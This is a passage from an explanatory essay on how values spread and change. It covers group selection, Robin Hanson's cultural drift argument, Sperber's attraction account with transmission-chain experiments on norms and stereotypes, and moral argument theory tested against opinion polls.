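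Absorbing the losers would defeat group selection on genes, since the survivors bring their genes with them and the groups become more alike. Culture can be different, because newcomers may adopt the norms of their hosts, whether to fit in or to avoid punishment. Suppose a norm costs its followers c compared with other members of their group, but gives groups a benefit b when everyone follows it. If F is the share of all variation that lies between groups, the norm can spread when

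b/c > (1 − F)/F

If 1% of the variation is between groups, the benefit to the group must be more than 99 times the loss to the individual. If 10% is, the benefit must be more than nine times the loss. Using the World Values Survey, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) found that the share of variation between neighbouring populations was roughly ten times as large for culture as for genes. Group selection is therefore far more plausible for values than for genes, though it may still be rare.

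This route is also slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) collected records of how often New Guinea clans died out. Turchin explains in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that a clan usually died out when it lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives elsewhere. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a useful norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

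A simple calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Suppose that clans with the norm never die out, that a share e of the other clans dies out each generation, and that surviving clans fill the vacant places in proportion to their numbers. The odds that a clan has the norm then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. At the median extinction rate of 16.7%, the norm spreads from 10% of clans to 90% in 24 generations, or about 600 years. The same spread takes about 290 years at the highest rate and about 6,800 at the lowest. These are best cases, because they assume the norm gives complete protection. If it only halved a clan's risk, the spread would take about 1,150 years at the median rate.

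In the basic equation, a value that completely protects its group from dying out has an s of about 0.007 a year at the median rate of group deaths. The odds of independence against obedience in Middletown grew at a rate of about 0.04 a year, more than five times as fast. At that rate, a value goes from 10% to 90% in about 110 years. When people change their minds as quickly as Americans did in the twentieth century, groups die out far too slowly to explain the change, and too slowly to correct it if the new value harms the group.

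Over longer periods the comparison can go the other way. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* used the family tree of a group of related languages to estimate how often their speakers' customs had changed. Across 11 customs and beliefs, the average rate was about three changes per 10,000 years, similar to earlier findings for other language families. Warfare, shamanism and beliefs about paternity changed about once in 10,000 years. Where internal change is that rare, a process that takes 600 years has plenty of time to take effect. However, these are features of whole societies, and their members' private values may have changed more often.

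Richerson and colleagues also acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which norms helped clans survive. And Turchin points out that clans are small parts of much larger groups with a shared language. Clans disappeared often, but whole peoples rarely did, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. Competition between clans can favour only norms that differ from clan to clan. A value shared by every clan that speaks a language would undergo selection only when that people competed with another, which seldom happened in New Guinea's mountains and forests.

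Useful norms can also spread without any group dying out, because people may copy a more successful neighbouring group or move to it. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, distinguishes these decisions by individuals from competition between groups. Copying and migration can work much faster than such competition, but they depend on people recognizing what made the neighbouring group successful. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on Robin Hanson's ideas, nation-states had realized by 1870 that Britain was winning and that they should copy whatever the British did. The author suggests that this is why people around the world wear suits, play golf and keep grass lawns. If so, countries that wanted Britain's power and wealth also copied habits that probably contributed to neither.

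The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection explains much of culture. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports his argument that people combine what they learn from many others with what they find out for themselves. A girl who learns about duty from her mother, two aunts, a priest and her own experience does not hold a copy of any one person's value, so the success of any one of them has little effect on what she passes on. This weakens the case for selection between individuals more than the case for selection between groups, since the members of a group could all learn from the same mixture of sources. It is also a problem for the view that values prevail because they are easily copied, which assumes that a value remains the same value as it passes from person to person.

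Supporters of group selection don't claim that it always prevails. Both *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* and Richerson and colleagues accept that imitation can spread harmful ideas of the kind Blackmore described. Richerson and colleagues think that conformity and punishment often keep such ideas from spreading between groups. But conformity and punishment can protect a harmful local norm as easily as a useful one, and then only competition with other groups would remove it.

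### Hanson's argument that selection has weakened

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this competition has largely stopped. He argues that humanity's great advantage is cultural evolution, which works only if there are enough different cultures and enough pressure on the bad ones, relative to how fast the world and the cultures themselves are changing. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his argument at length.

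Hanson distinguishes what one person or firm can change from what a whole culture has to change together. A company can try a new machine, and its rivals will copy it if it makes money. He sees no problem with this kind of change, and points to record rates of innovation. But one couple can't easily test a new norm about marriage or the status of parents, because the results depend on what everyone around them does. Only competition between whole cultures can test such norms. He compares them to the features that define a biological species, which in his view evolve best when there are many small species.

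Hanson then argues that every condition for this kind of evolution has got worse. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures hardly ever die now, because of peace, health and wealth. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, so old norms go out of date quickly. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a culture survive. He concludes that values are now drifting and that most drift will make them worse adapted.

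The New Guinea figures show how much the second of these changes could matter. If only 1% of cultures died out in each generation, even a norm that gave complete protection would take about 11,000 years to spread from 10% of cultures to 90%. Its s would be about 0.0004 a year, a hundredth of the rate of change in Middletown. His picture of the past is also plausible if customs once changed as slowly as the Tupi study estimates. But the records of clan warfare don't show that selection used to produce good norms for larger societies. Turchin calls warfare in New Guinea "completely counter-productive" from this point of view, because so much of it was between clans that shared a culture.

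Hanson's main evidence that values have become maladaptive is falling birth rates, and he thinks rising mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness may be further signs. Falling birth rates are direct evidence of poor fit if fit means leaving descendants, but much weaker evidence if fit means serving the holder, since a couple with one child may be content with their choice. The other trends would count against modern values in either sense of fit, but they could have causes other than a lack of competition between cultures.

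The survey evidence also complicates the claim that cultures have merged, because Jackson and Medvedev found that national values have been moving apart since 1981. Hanson could answer that they polled whole populations, while he is describing elites, and that forty years of divergence would not restore the variety lost over the previous two centuries. Still, Australians and Pakistanis are moving in opposite directions on obedience, so more variety is left than the word "monoculture" implies.

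Even without competition between groups, changes in values aren't necessarily drift in the ordinary sense of random movement. People may accept an activist's proposal because it makes their lives better or because they find the argument convincing. A norm against beating children could spread for both reasons. That wouldn't guarantee that the norm helps a society survive for centuries, which is Hanson's concern.

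Hanson predicts that population decline will stop innovation in about 50 to 100 years, and that the descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually build a new civilization. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls the innovation forecast the weakest part of his argument. The forecast rests on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson cites, wrote that his own results "are not a forecast". Boyd thinks universities and other specialized institutions have made science less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts it will arrive in time.

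*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection between cultures is working as it should. The losses Hanson lists, including innovation and liberal attitudes, are things his own culture values. In what appears to be his reply, Hanson agrees that this is the point and says people should want to save what they value, just as Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. His warning therefore relies on two kinds of fit. He judges modern values to be failing because they don't help their culture survive, but the loss matters to him because he endorses many of those values.

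## The case that minds rebuild values rather than copy them

Selection between people or groups works only if values stay roughly the same as they pass from one person to the next, and the French anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that ideas usually do. In *Explaining Culture* (1996), he argued that people can't copy an idea directly because they never see it, so they have to infer it from what others say and do. If most people make similar inferences, the same few ideas will keep appearing, even if people are no more likely to pass those ideas on than others.

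### What a learner has to fill in

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can imitate the sound, but nobody can show her the meaning. When an adult admires a terrier and calls it a nice dog, the child has to work out that the word also covers poodles, but not cats. Learning a value is more like learning the meaning than the sound. A boy whose father sends him to bed for answering back might conclude that he should obey his father, that he should obey all adults, or only that he should keep quiet when his father is tired.

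Filling in gaps can also correct mistakes. If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student will often write it correctly in her notes without noticing the error. If students only copied, the misspelling would pass from one set of notes to the next. So a tradition can stay stable even though nobody reproduces it accurately, if people's changes tend toward the same form, called an attractor. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) quotes Sperber's warning that pointing to an attractor explains nothing by itself. Researchers still have to find what biases the changes. The cause may be human biology, as when colour vision leads everyone's idea of red toward the same shade, or something local, such as the language people already speak.

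Sperber and like-minded anthropologists have mostly studied biases that all humans share. According to Morin's *When does psychology drive culture?* (2011), one of their main hypotheses is that ideas owe most of their success and stability to universal mechanisms of the mind. On this view, if deference to elders is common around the world, that may be because children everywhere read the same lesson into how adults behave.

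This is a serious objection to meme theory. Dawkins dealt with inaccurate copying by counting only the core that all versions of an idea share as the meme, but that core may be what people rebuild for themselves. The objection is weaker against other models of cultural selection. As *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (2012) points out, it rules out selection only if selection requires copying as exact as that of genes, and Boyd and Richerson never assumed that. Their condition for the spread of a harmful trait can hold even if learners make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are not too frequent or too one-sided.

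One-sided mistakes can decide the outcome by themselves. Claidière and colleagues imagine English speakers borrowing the Latin word "data", which some pronounce "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one in the next round, so neither is better at reproducing itself. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because hearers fit the word to English sounds, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If r is the number of people saying "day-ta" for each person saying "dar-ta", the ratio in the next round is

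(4 + 5r) / (5 + 0.1r)

This stops changing when r² = 40, or r is about 6.3. Even if only one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta" at the start, 86% say it after 40 rounds, and the share stays there. Under the basic equation, the shares would never change, because neither pronunciation has a copying advantage.

### Whether selection decides the outcome anyway

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that people rebuild ideas and that most ideas vary by degrees instead of coming in separate units. They then tried to show that selection could still determine which idea prevails.

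Henrich and Boyd give the example of what people in Illinois consider a fair contract between a landowner and a tenant farmer. In some communities the two split the crop equally, and in others the landowner gets twice as much as the farmer. Contracts vary little within a community, although the quality of the land varies a lot. Henrich and Boyd suggest that simple ratios attract people because they are easier to think about and remember than complicated ones.

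Let x be a person's idea of the fair contract, with 0 for an equal split and 1 for two to one. The model repeats these steps:

1. A learner picks someone to learn from. The chance of picking a person with idea x is proportional to 1 + sx, so people closer to two to one have a small advantage, perhaps because they are more successful.
2. The learner infers that person's idea but shifts it toward an attractor. Ideas below a threshold m move part of the way to 0, and ideas above it move part of the way to 1.
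3. The learner adopts the result.

Henrich and Boyd separate the two influences with an equation devised by the theorist George Price. If w is how likely a person is to serve as a model for others, and bars mark averages, then

w̄·Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w·Δx)

The term Cov(w, x) is the effect of whom people choose to learn from. The term E(w·Δx) is the effect of how they alter what they learn. In a simulation with 200 people, each learner moved halfway to an attractor and s was 0.05. At that rate, only about 3% of the original distance is left after five rounds, and nearly everyone believes in one of the two simple contracts. There is then almost nothing left to alter, so only the choice of models matters. If p is the share of people who favour two to one, it changes in each round by

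Δp = s·p(1 − p) / (1 + sp)

When s is small, this is nearly the basic equation. The simulation began with ideas spread evenly and m at 0.6, which put 40% of people on the two-to-one side. That side's share takes about 100 rounds to reach 99% under this formula. Attraction acts much faster than selection here, but selection determines which contract everyone ends up with. The attractors also provide the separate, competing variants that Sperber said culture lacked.

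Henrich and Boyd also asked whether frequent mistakes would destroy a tradition. Suppose there are two values, and learners misread which one a person holds 20% of the time. If each learner copies one person, a value held by 80% of the population falls to 68% in the next generation, then to 61%, and continues toward 50%. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever value seems more common, most of the mistakes cancel out and the tradition survives. A value that everyone holds then slips to 98% in the next generation and settles at about 97%.

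This works because the mistakes are equally likely in both directions, but Sperber argues that they often aren't. Suppose instead that learners mistake the established value for its rival 40% of the time and never make the opposite mistake. Even if they observe ten people and follow the apparent majority, the established value drops from 100% to 73% in one generation, then to 36% and 3% over the next two. Conformity can therefore protect a value from random errors, but not from frequent errors in one direction.

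In their remaining model, people learn a skill such as making arrows. Everyone tries to copy the best arrow-maker and most do worse, but with enough learners somebody may do better by luck. If α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much learners' results vary, average skill rises when the number of learners is greater than

e^(α/β − 0.577)

Improvement takes 84 learners when α is five times β, and nearly 1,700 when it is eight times β. This counters the claim that poor copying makes improvement impossible, but it applies better to skills than to values. A hunter's catch shows who is worth copying, whereas people who disagree about obedience will also disagree about who is the best example. Henrich and Boyd themselves didn't expect steady improvement in some religious beliefs.

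Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that selection and attraction both affect the outcome. One of their two main criticisms, as Acerbi and Mesoudi explain, is that Henrich and Boyd placed the idea favoured by selection exactly on an attractor. If people most often learned from farmers who gave the landowner 55% of the crop, learners would keep rounding this to an equal split, and the community would settle there. Selection would have determined which attractor the community reached, but the 55% contract it favoured would not survive.

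The other criticism is that nobody in the model can escape an attractor. Every learner who learns from someone leaning toward two to one moves closer to that ratio. Claidière and Sperber treat attraction as probabilistic, so learners usually shift toward the nearer attractor but sometimes end up at the other. The relative strength of attraction and selection then affects the outcome.

Adding these crossings to the basic equation shows how much. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013) describes a general equation of this kind, with separate terms for selection and for learners' biases. With two values, it can take the form

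dp/dt = s·p(1 − p) − u·p + v(1 − p)

Here u is the rate at which people rebuild the value as its rival, and v is the rate at which they rebuild the rival as the value. Suppose v is zero and s is 0.04 a year, about the rate at which independence gained on strict obedience in Middletown. If u is 0.01, the value rises only to 75% of the population. If u is greater than 0.04, the value disappears despite its copying advantage. Henrich and Boyd are right when u and v are close to zero, which happens when attractors are so strong that hardly anyone rebuilds one value as the other, but the reply is right when such rebuilding is about as frequent as conversions.

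Acerbi and Mesoudi found the reply more convincing but thought models couldn't settle the question, because either side could choose assumptions that favored it. Researchers need to measure how often people alter what they learn, and in which direction. They usually do this with a transmission chain, an experiment that works like the game of telephone.

### How warnings turn into prohibitions

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, used transmission chains to test whether advice could turn into a rule without anyone intending it. They suspected that two habits would combine to cause this. Teachers keep things short, so "don't eat the berries, they're poisonous" becomes "don't eat the berries". Learners who hear an order without a reason tend to assume that disobeying it is forbidden, not just unwise.

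In the main study, American adults read about an island with two kinds of creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. They learned that a certain action was dangerous for Glerks. In one version purple berries were poisonous to them, and in another tigers lived in the purple caves. Participants imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. They then rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 to 6. People in the next generation saw only a message written by someone in the previous generation, then wrote their own message and rated the same statements. The study recruited 90 participants per generation for each of five versions, and after exclusions, 368 chains ran through all four generations.

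Bare orders became more common with each generation, and messages that gave a reason became rarer. The average rating for "forbidden" rose from 3.48 among people who had just read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. For "punished" it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The middle of the scale is 3.5, so on average people made a steady but modest shift from mild disagreement to mild agreement.

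It also occurred in a study that described the berries only as "icky", with no mention of danger. In the fourth generation, 39% of messages were bare orders, 32% combined an order with a reason and 20% gave only a reason. People who received a bare order rated the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than people who received an order with a reason, which supports the proposed explanation. Participants also invented a danger. The average "unsafe" rating rose from 2.7 in the first generation to 4.6 in the fourth, although nobody had told the first generation that the berries could hurt anyone.

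In another study, participants still spoke as Glerks, but the berries were dangerous only to Hibbles. At first, 9% of participants gave a bare order telling Glerks not to eat the berries. By the fourth generation, 44% did. The warning had become a rule that no longer served the Glerks following it, since they could eat the berries safely.

The effect was weaker in two of the studies. When participants imagined teaching a newcomer instead of a child, ratings for "forbidden" and "punished" rose, but ratings for "allowed" and "permitted" did not fall reliably. This may only reflect the smaller sample of 71 chains, since the estimated declines were nearly as large as in the main study. In the other study, the first generation read that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries. The prohibition survived, but the share of statements that gave only the prohibition fell from 91% to 63% as people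 began to add that the berries were unsafe.

The ratings suggest that people were drawn toward an attractor. Ratings of "forbidden" rose by about 0.24 points per generation in chains that began with a danger and fell by about 0.21 in chains that began with a flat prohibition. After four generations they were still apart, at 4.32 and 4.93 respectively, so it is unclear whether they would have met. But a rule that was merely easy to copy should not have weakened in chains that began with it.

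These results concern values only indirectly, since a ban on purple berries is a norm about one action, and participants reported what was forbidden among Glerks rather than what they themselves thought was wrong. Partington and colleagues suggest that respect for property could have developed in the same way. Taking territory from an occupant who will fight for it is risky, and advice against trying could have become a moral rule. That would fit the argument that property rules solve a problem of cooperation, but once people have forgotten the reason for a rule, they can't easily tell when it has stopped being useful to them.

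### Stereotypes that return from memory

Participants in the berry studies knew they were writing for someone else, so their idea of what a learner needed may have shaped the messages. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* (Dallimore, Smith and colleagues, 2024) removed this influence by asking people only to remember. Each participant studied 16 faces, half of them women's, with six personality traits for each, and later tried to pick the right traits from a list of 48. The next participant studied those answers as if they were correct. Nobody knew they were part of a chain. At the start, every face had two stereotypically feminine traits, such as caring, two stereotypically masculine ones, such as arrogant, and two neutral ones.

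Each experiment had 16 chains of four people. Dallimore and colleagues predicted that by the end of the chains, traits matching a person's sex would outnumber traits that went against it. In the first experiment this prediction failed. The share of matching traits rose from 31% to 39%, but mismatched traits stayed at 36%, and the final gap was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in how the two kinds of trait changed also fell just short of statistical significance.

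They then tried to strengthen the bias by giving the faces jobs. When the faces belonged to a "community outreach team" or a "social resources team", 41% of the final traits matched the stereotype and 29% went against it. With masculine-sounding teams, the figures were 44% and 27%. The effect was weaker in a fourth experiment, where the faces appeared in a single-gender setting. So the bias can accumulate quickly, but only when something in the situation brings the stereotype to mind. The participants were students, mostly women in the first two experiments, and the researchers did not preregister their predictions.

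Stereotypes are beliefs about what people are like, although they can support values about how men and women should behave, so the experiments are better evidence about attractors than about values. The participants brought the stereotype with them, at least partly from their own culture. The chains therefore show how a culture can restore an idea missing from the material people are given, but not where the idea came from. If the wider culture changed, the attractor could move.

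### Telling attraction apart from transmissibility

Both accounts predict that ideas people find easy to grasp and remember will become common, so the popularity of an easy idea doesn't favour either. *Culture without copying or selection* (2021) distinguishes transmission bias, which makes some content more likely to be passed on, from attraction, which makes people more likely to alter content in a particular way. Under attraction, a value can gain holders even through contact with people who don't hold it, which transmissibility doesn't account for. The prohibition on purple berries spread this way from people who had read only that the berries were dangerous.

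Some researchers use "attraction" more broadly, which hides this difference. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of it. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that attraction would then mean any directional change in culture, which is already called "cultural evolution". Researchers can test attraction against copying only in Acerbi and Mesoudi's narrower sense, which covers just the changes people make to what they learn.

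One test starts with a population in which nobody holds the value. Attraction can produce the value there, but a copying advantage can't, because there is no one to copy. Another test starts with several populations that hold different mixtures of values. If attraction is stronger than selection, the populations should end up with similar mixtures, and minority values should keep reappearing. If selection is stronger, the better-copied value should take over wherever some people already hold it.

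Experimenters can also separate the processes directly. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a pair of experiments in which Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas had some people retell stories from memory, while others could only choose which unaltered stories to read and pass on. Disgusting material did better in both cases, and choice seemed to have the larger effect. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with values.

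Whether minds copy values or rebuild them may also depend on how finely researchers divide what people learn. Suppose a mother values obedience, honesty and piety, and her daughter takes on only obedience and honesty. If the unit is a single value, the daughter has copied two and dropped one, which is selection, but if the unit is the mother's whole outlook, the daughter has transformed it. Researchers therefore have to choose the unit before they look at the results.

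The surveys of American and British parents can't distinguish between the two accounts, because they record only which qualities people chose. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to ask parents and their grown children what they mean by obedience, and check whether the children's versions shift toward the same idea. If families with strict and lenient ideas of obedience both produced children with a moderate one, that would be evidence of attraction.

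The speed of the change is also hard to explain by universal psychology alone. Human minds did not change between 1924 and 1978, yet strict obedience lost much of its support in Middletown. Attraction could still explain this if something local, such as longer schooling or different jobs, had changed how children interpreted their parents' demands. But those are also the causes in the suitability account, and the two accounts would differ only over whether the new value served people better or just came more naturally to them.

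## The case that arguments decide which moral opinions win

Parents who stopped demanding strict obedience may have heard better arguments against it than for it. People give reasons for their moral opinions, and some kinds of reason convince more listeners than others. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson argued that this difference explains which opinions gain ground over decades, and how fast. They call this moral argument theory.

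The theory mostly concerns opinions about particular issues, such as whether gay couples should have the right to marry. It takes people's underlying values as given and predicts which way opinions will shift when people with different values argue.

### How the better-supported opinion gains ground

The theory starts from a psychological distinction between individualizing moral arguments, which concern harm, fairness and liberty, and binding ones, which concern loyalty, authority and purity (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025, *Global directions of change in moral norms*). Surveys suggest that conservatives care about both kinds and liberals mainly about individualizing ones. An opinion has an argument advantage if individualizing arguments support it better than they support the opposite opinion. Support for same-sex marriage has this advantage because supporters usually appeal to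 fairness and liberty, while opponents appeal to purity and authority.

The model works as follows:

1. A person hears an argument for an opinion that someone else holds.
2. A conservative who disagrees changes sides with the same probability whichever opinion the argument supports.
3. A liberal who disagrees is as likely as a conservative to move to the opinion with the argument advantage, but less likely to leave it. The reduction, a, is the size of the advantage, and can be anything up to 1.
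4. The process repeats across the population.

Let P be the share of the whole population that holds the advantaged opinion, and let L and C be the shares among liberals and conservatives. Let k be the yearly chance of hearing someone's argument, multiplied by the chance that a relevant argument changes the hearer's mind. The yearly changes are then

ΔL = k[(1 − L)P − (1 − a)L(1 − P)]

ΔC = k(P − C)

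Suppose that half the population is liberal, k is 0.2, a is 0.4, and both groups start evenly split. In the first year, the advantaged opinion rises from 50% to 52% among liberals. It stays at 50% among conservatives because they hear as many arguments from one side as from the other. In the second year, conservatives meet slightly more people who hold the advantaged opinion, so it begins to spread among them too. *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology*, a conference abstract by Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, describes conservatives as being in "a constant state of catching up".

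If q is the share of liberals in the population, the two equations combine to give

ΔP = k·q·a·L(1 − P)

When the two groups hold similar opinions, L is close to P, and the equation is almost the basic one with a copying advantage of k·q·a. In the example, that advantage is 0.04 a year, about the rate at which independence gained on strict obedience in Middletown.

In the same example, the gap between liberals and conservatives grows to about 10 percentage points after roughly 15 years, when about 65% of the population holds the advantaged opinion, then shrinks as conservatives catch up. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, point out that liberals and conservatives have moved in the same direction on many moral issues, although most theories of polarization suggest they should move apart.

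The model applies only if people discuss the issue and sometimes change their minds. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review evidence that people resist both arguments and group pressure more when they see their opinion as a moral matter. If both sides resisted equally, opinion would change more slowly but in the same direction. But suppose that opponents of the advantaged opinion moralize it more and are only half as open to persuasion as its supporters. With a at 0.4, evenly split liberals would then leave the opinion faster than they joined it (0.6 against 0.5), and conservatives would leave it faster still. As in the earlier result about closed minds, being hard to persuade can matter more than having the more persuasive case.

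### Tests on American polls

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) explains how to measure an argument advantage. Participants answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. They then see a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and tick those that justify their own answer and those they expect the other side to use. If 60% tick an argument for one opinion and 10% tick it for the opposite opinion, the difference is 0.5. The opinion's argument advantage is the average difference across all the individualizing arguments. The scores hardly depend on who does the rating, even when the raters are on opposite sides of an issue.

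The 2019 study compared the theory's predictions for 74 issues with more than 40 years of American polling. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, opinions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness were more likely to gain support, and gained it faster. Support for gay rights rose quickly because opponents relied on arguments about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly because both sides had strong arguments.

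In a later study, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.79 between a policy's argument advantage and its trend in public support across 35 moral policies in the General Social Survey. Argument advantage thus accounts for about 62% of the variation in trends. Among these policies, support for legal abortion whenever a woman wants one rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018, and support for removing a pro-homosexuality book from the library fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018. In the basic equation, these changes correspond to copying advantages of about 0.017 a year for legal abortion and 0.032 a year for keeping the book.

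In these studies, participants rated the arguments after most of the changes had happened, so a forecast is a better test. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson published predictions for 102 opinions before the next wave of the General Social Survey came out, and the survey then asked about 60 of them. The predictions got the direction of change right for 68% of these, compared with 60% for a forecast that extended past trends. But the sizes of the changes were much harder to predict. The predictions' typical error was 5.4 percentage points, the same as for extending the trends and barely better than the 5.7 points from assuming no change.

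The pandemic made this a difficult test. The survey moved from interviews to the internet, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The period also included the protests over George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol. When the researchers set aside 14 items connected with those events, their forecasts got the direction of change right for 76% of the rest and also predicted its size better than the trend forecast did. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Their forecasts extend to 2030, and the theory should predict better over longer periods, because passing events matter less.

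### Tests in other countries

If the same arguments support the same opinions everywhere, opinion should move in similar directions in different countries. *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) tested this in the United States and Britain. The two countries showed almost identical patterns of change on the 27 issues that had been polled over time in both.

The 2025 global study covered 33 issues in 94 societies and used argument ratings from 965 people in the United States and Greece. Ratings from the two countries agreed almost perfectly. Argument advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the direction and speed of opinion change. The view that homosexuality can be justified rose the most, with its odds growing about 1.9-fold per decade. There was also moderate evidence that opinion moved faster toward the advantaged side in societies that relied more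 on individualizing arguments.

The theory did best when the arguments clearly favoured one side. Opinion moved the predicted way on 13 of the 16 issues where the argument advantage was at least 0.3 in either direction, but on only six of the other 17. Of the 13 successes, 11 concerned sex, marriage or the roles of men and women, and some overlapped, such as two questions about homosexuality and two about sex before marriage. The other two were about the right to protest. So the global results depend heavily on one area of life, where other theories also predict change. Inglehart and Welzel's security account, for instance, predicts growing tolerance of other people's ways of living.

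Strimling and his colleagues discuss one case in which the arguments clearly failed to decide opinion. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, even though the arguments strongly favoured it. The researchers suggest that people became more worried about the economic and social effects of immigration as the number of migrants rose, and this change in circumstances outweighed the arguments.

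Two other results concern obedience. The arguments were about as strongly against following a superior's instructions at work when one disagrees with them as they were against condemning premarital sex. Yet opinion about following instructions did not change, while condemnation of premarital sex declined. Acceptance of parents beating their children even rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although the arguments were against it. The earlier finding that Pakistanis came to value obedience in children more and Australians less is hard to reconcile with a theory in which opinion moves in the same direction in every country, only at different speeds.

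*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a follow-up with 25,422 participants in 90 societies, also reports mixed results. Norms about everyday behaviour had become more permissive overall in the last twenty years, but stricter about the most inconsiderate and the most vulgar behaviour. The stricter norms about inconsiderate acts fit a growing concern with harm, but those about vulgar acts are harder to explain if arguments about purity are losing influence.

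### Whether arguments cause the change

A correlation between arguments and trends doesn't show that people changed their minds because of the arguments. In the global study, opinion moved away from positions with strong binding arguments about as consistently as it moved toward positions with strong individualizing ones (correlations of −0.65 and 0.63). Prosperity or longer schooling might have weakened respect for authority and tradition directly, in which case the same opinions would have won even if the arguments had persuaded no one.

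Some evidence suggests that arguments influence which moral opinions win. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues found that people with better verbal ability were more likely to hold the advantaged opinions, even after the researchers allowed for education and income. The difference was largest among liberals, as the theory predicts, because people have to recognize binding arguments before they can reject them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal opinions than liberals who didn't, while conservatives' opinions had little connection with how often they discussed politics. Both patterns fit the theory, but the second may also arise because committed liberals seek out political discussion.

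Early experiments that directly tested the effect of arguments had mixed results. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. In an article from the Institute for Futures Studies, Strimling described the result as a "built-in moral tilt", in which arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuade conservatives. This supports the model's central assumption, although opinions that change immediately after an argument may not stay changed.

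People may also choose their arguments to match opinions they already hold. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes research on sex work in which supporters and opponents of decriminalization both said harm was highly important to their position. But how much people cared about harm in general did not predict which side they were on. If people tend to find fairness arguments for opinions that are already winning, today's ratings will favour those opinions whatever caused them to win.

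The theory assumes that each opinion's argument advantage stays much the same over time, which Strimling and his colleagues say nobody has tested directly. The overall supply of moral arguments has changed. According to a World Economic Forum article (2019), harm-based moral language declined from 1900 to the 1970s and rose steeply from about 1980. Strict obedience lost most of its support in Middletown during the decline. New Savanna's *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (2025) reports Michael Jetter's finding that morally universal language became rarer in books between 1800 and 2000 in every language he studied. The words in books are only a rough guide to how people argue with their neighbours, but these trends make it risky to apply present-day ratings to the past century.

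In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) introduce a tool for tracing when concepts took on moral meaning. Researchers could use a tool like this to check whether people began discussing homosexuality in terms of fairness before or after public opinion became more accepting. If the fairness arguments came first, that would support the theory.

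### Is an argument advantage a kind of transmissibility or a sign of fit?

In the model, an argument advantage is a form of transmissibility because it helps an opinion win converts, but the winning opinion need not be good for anyone. According to Strimling and Eriksson (2015), the population in the original model moves toward the positions of whichever group has the narrower set of values. Liberals win in the model because they ignore some arguments that conservatives take seriously. If a large group instead accepted only arguments about purity while everyone else accepted all kinds, opinion would move toward purity. If two equally large groups each ignored the other's arguments, the effects would roughly cancel out.

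The measure of argument advantage also doesn't capture whether an argument is sound. A participant can tick "someone is denied his or her rights" for a position without saying whether anyone has such a right. And arguments about fairness may appeal to people for reasons unrelated to their merits. *Intuitive Theories and the Cultural Evolution of Morality* (2024) proposes that some ways of thinking about morality succeed because they take little mental effort or improve people's reputations.

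The case for fit starts from the fact that hardly anyone rejects arguments about harm and fairness. In every society in the global study with suitable data, people relied on these arguments more than on binding ones. The simplest explanation is that everyone can be hurt or cheated, so a rule against harm or unfairness serves almost anyone who holds it. These may also be the arguments people would still accept on reflection. If so, an opinion has an argument advantage partly because it fits its holders, and that fit makes it easier to transmit.

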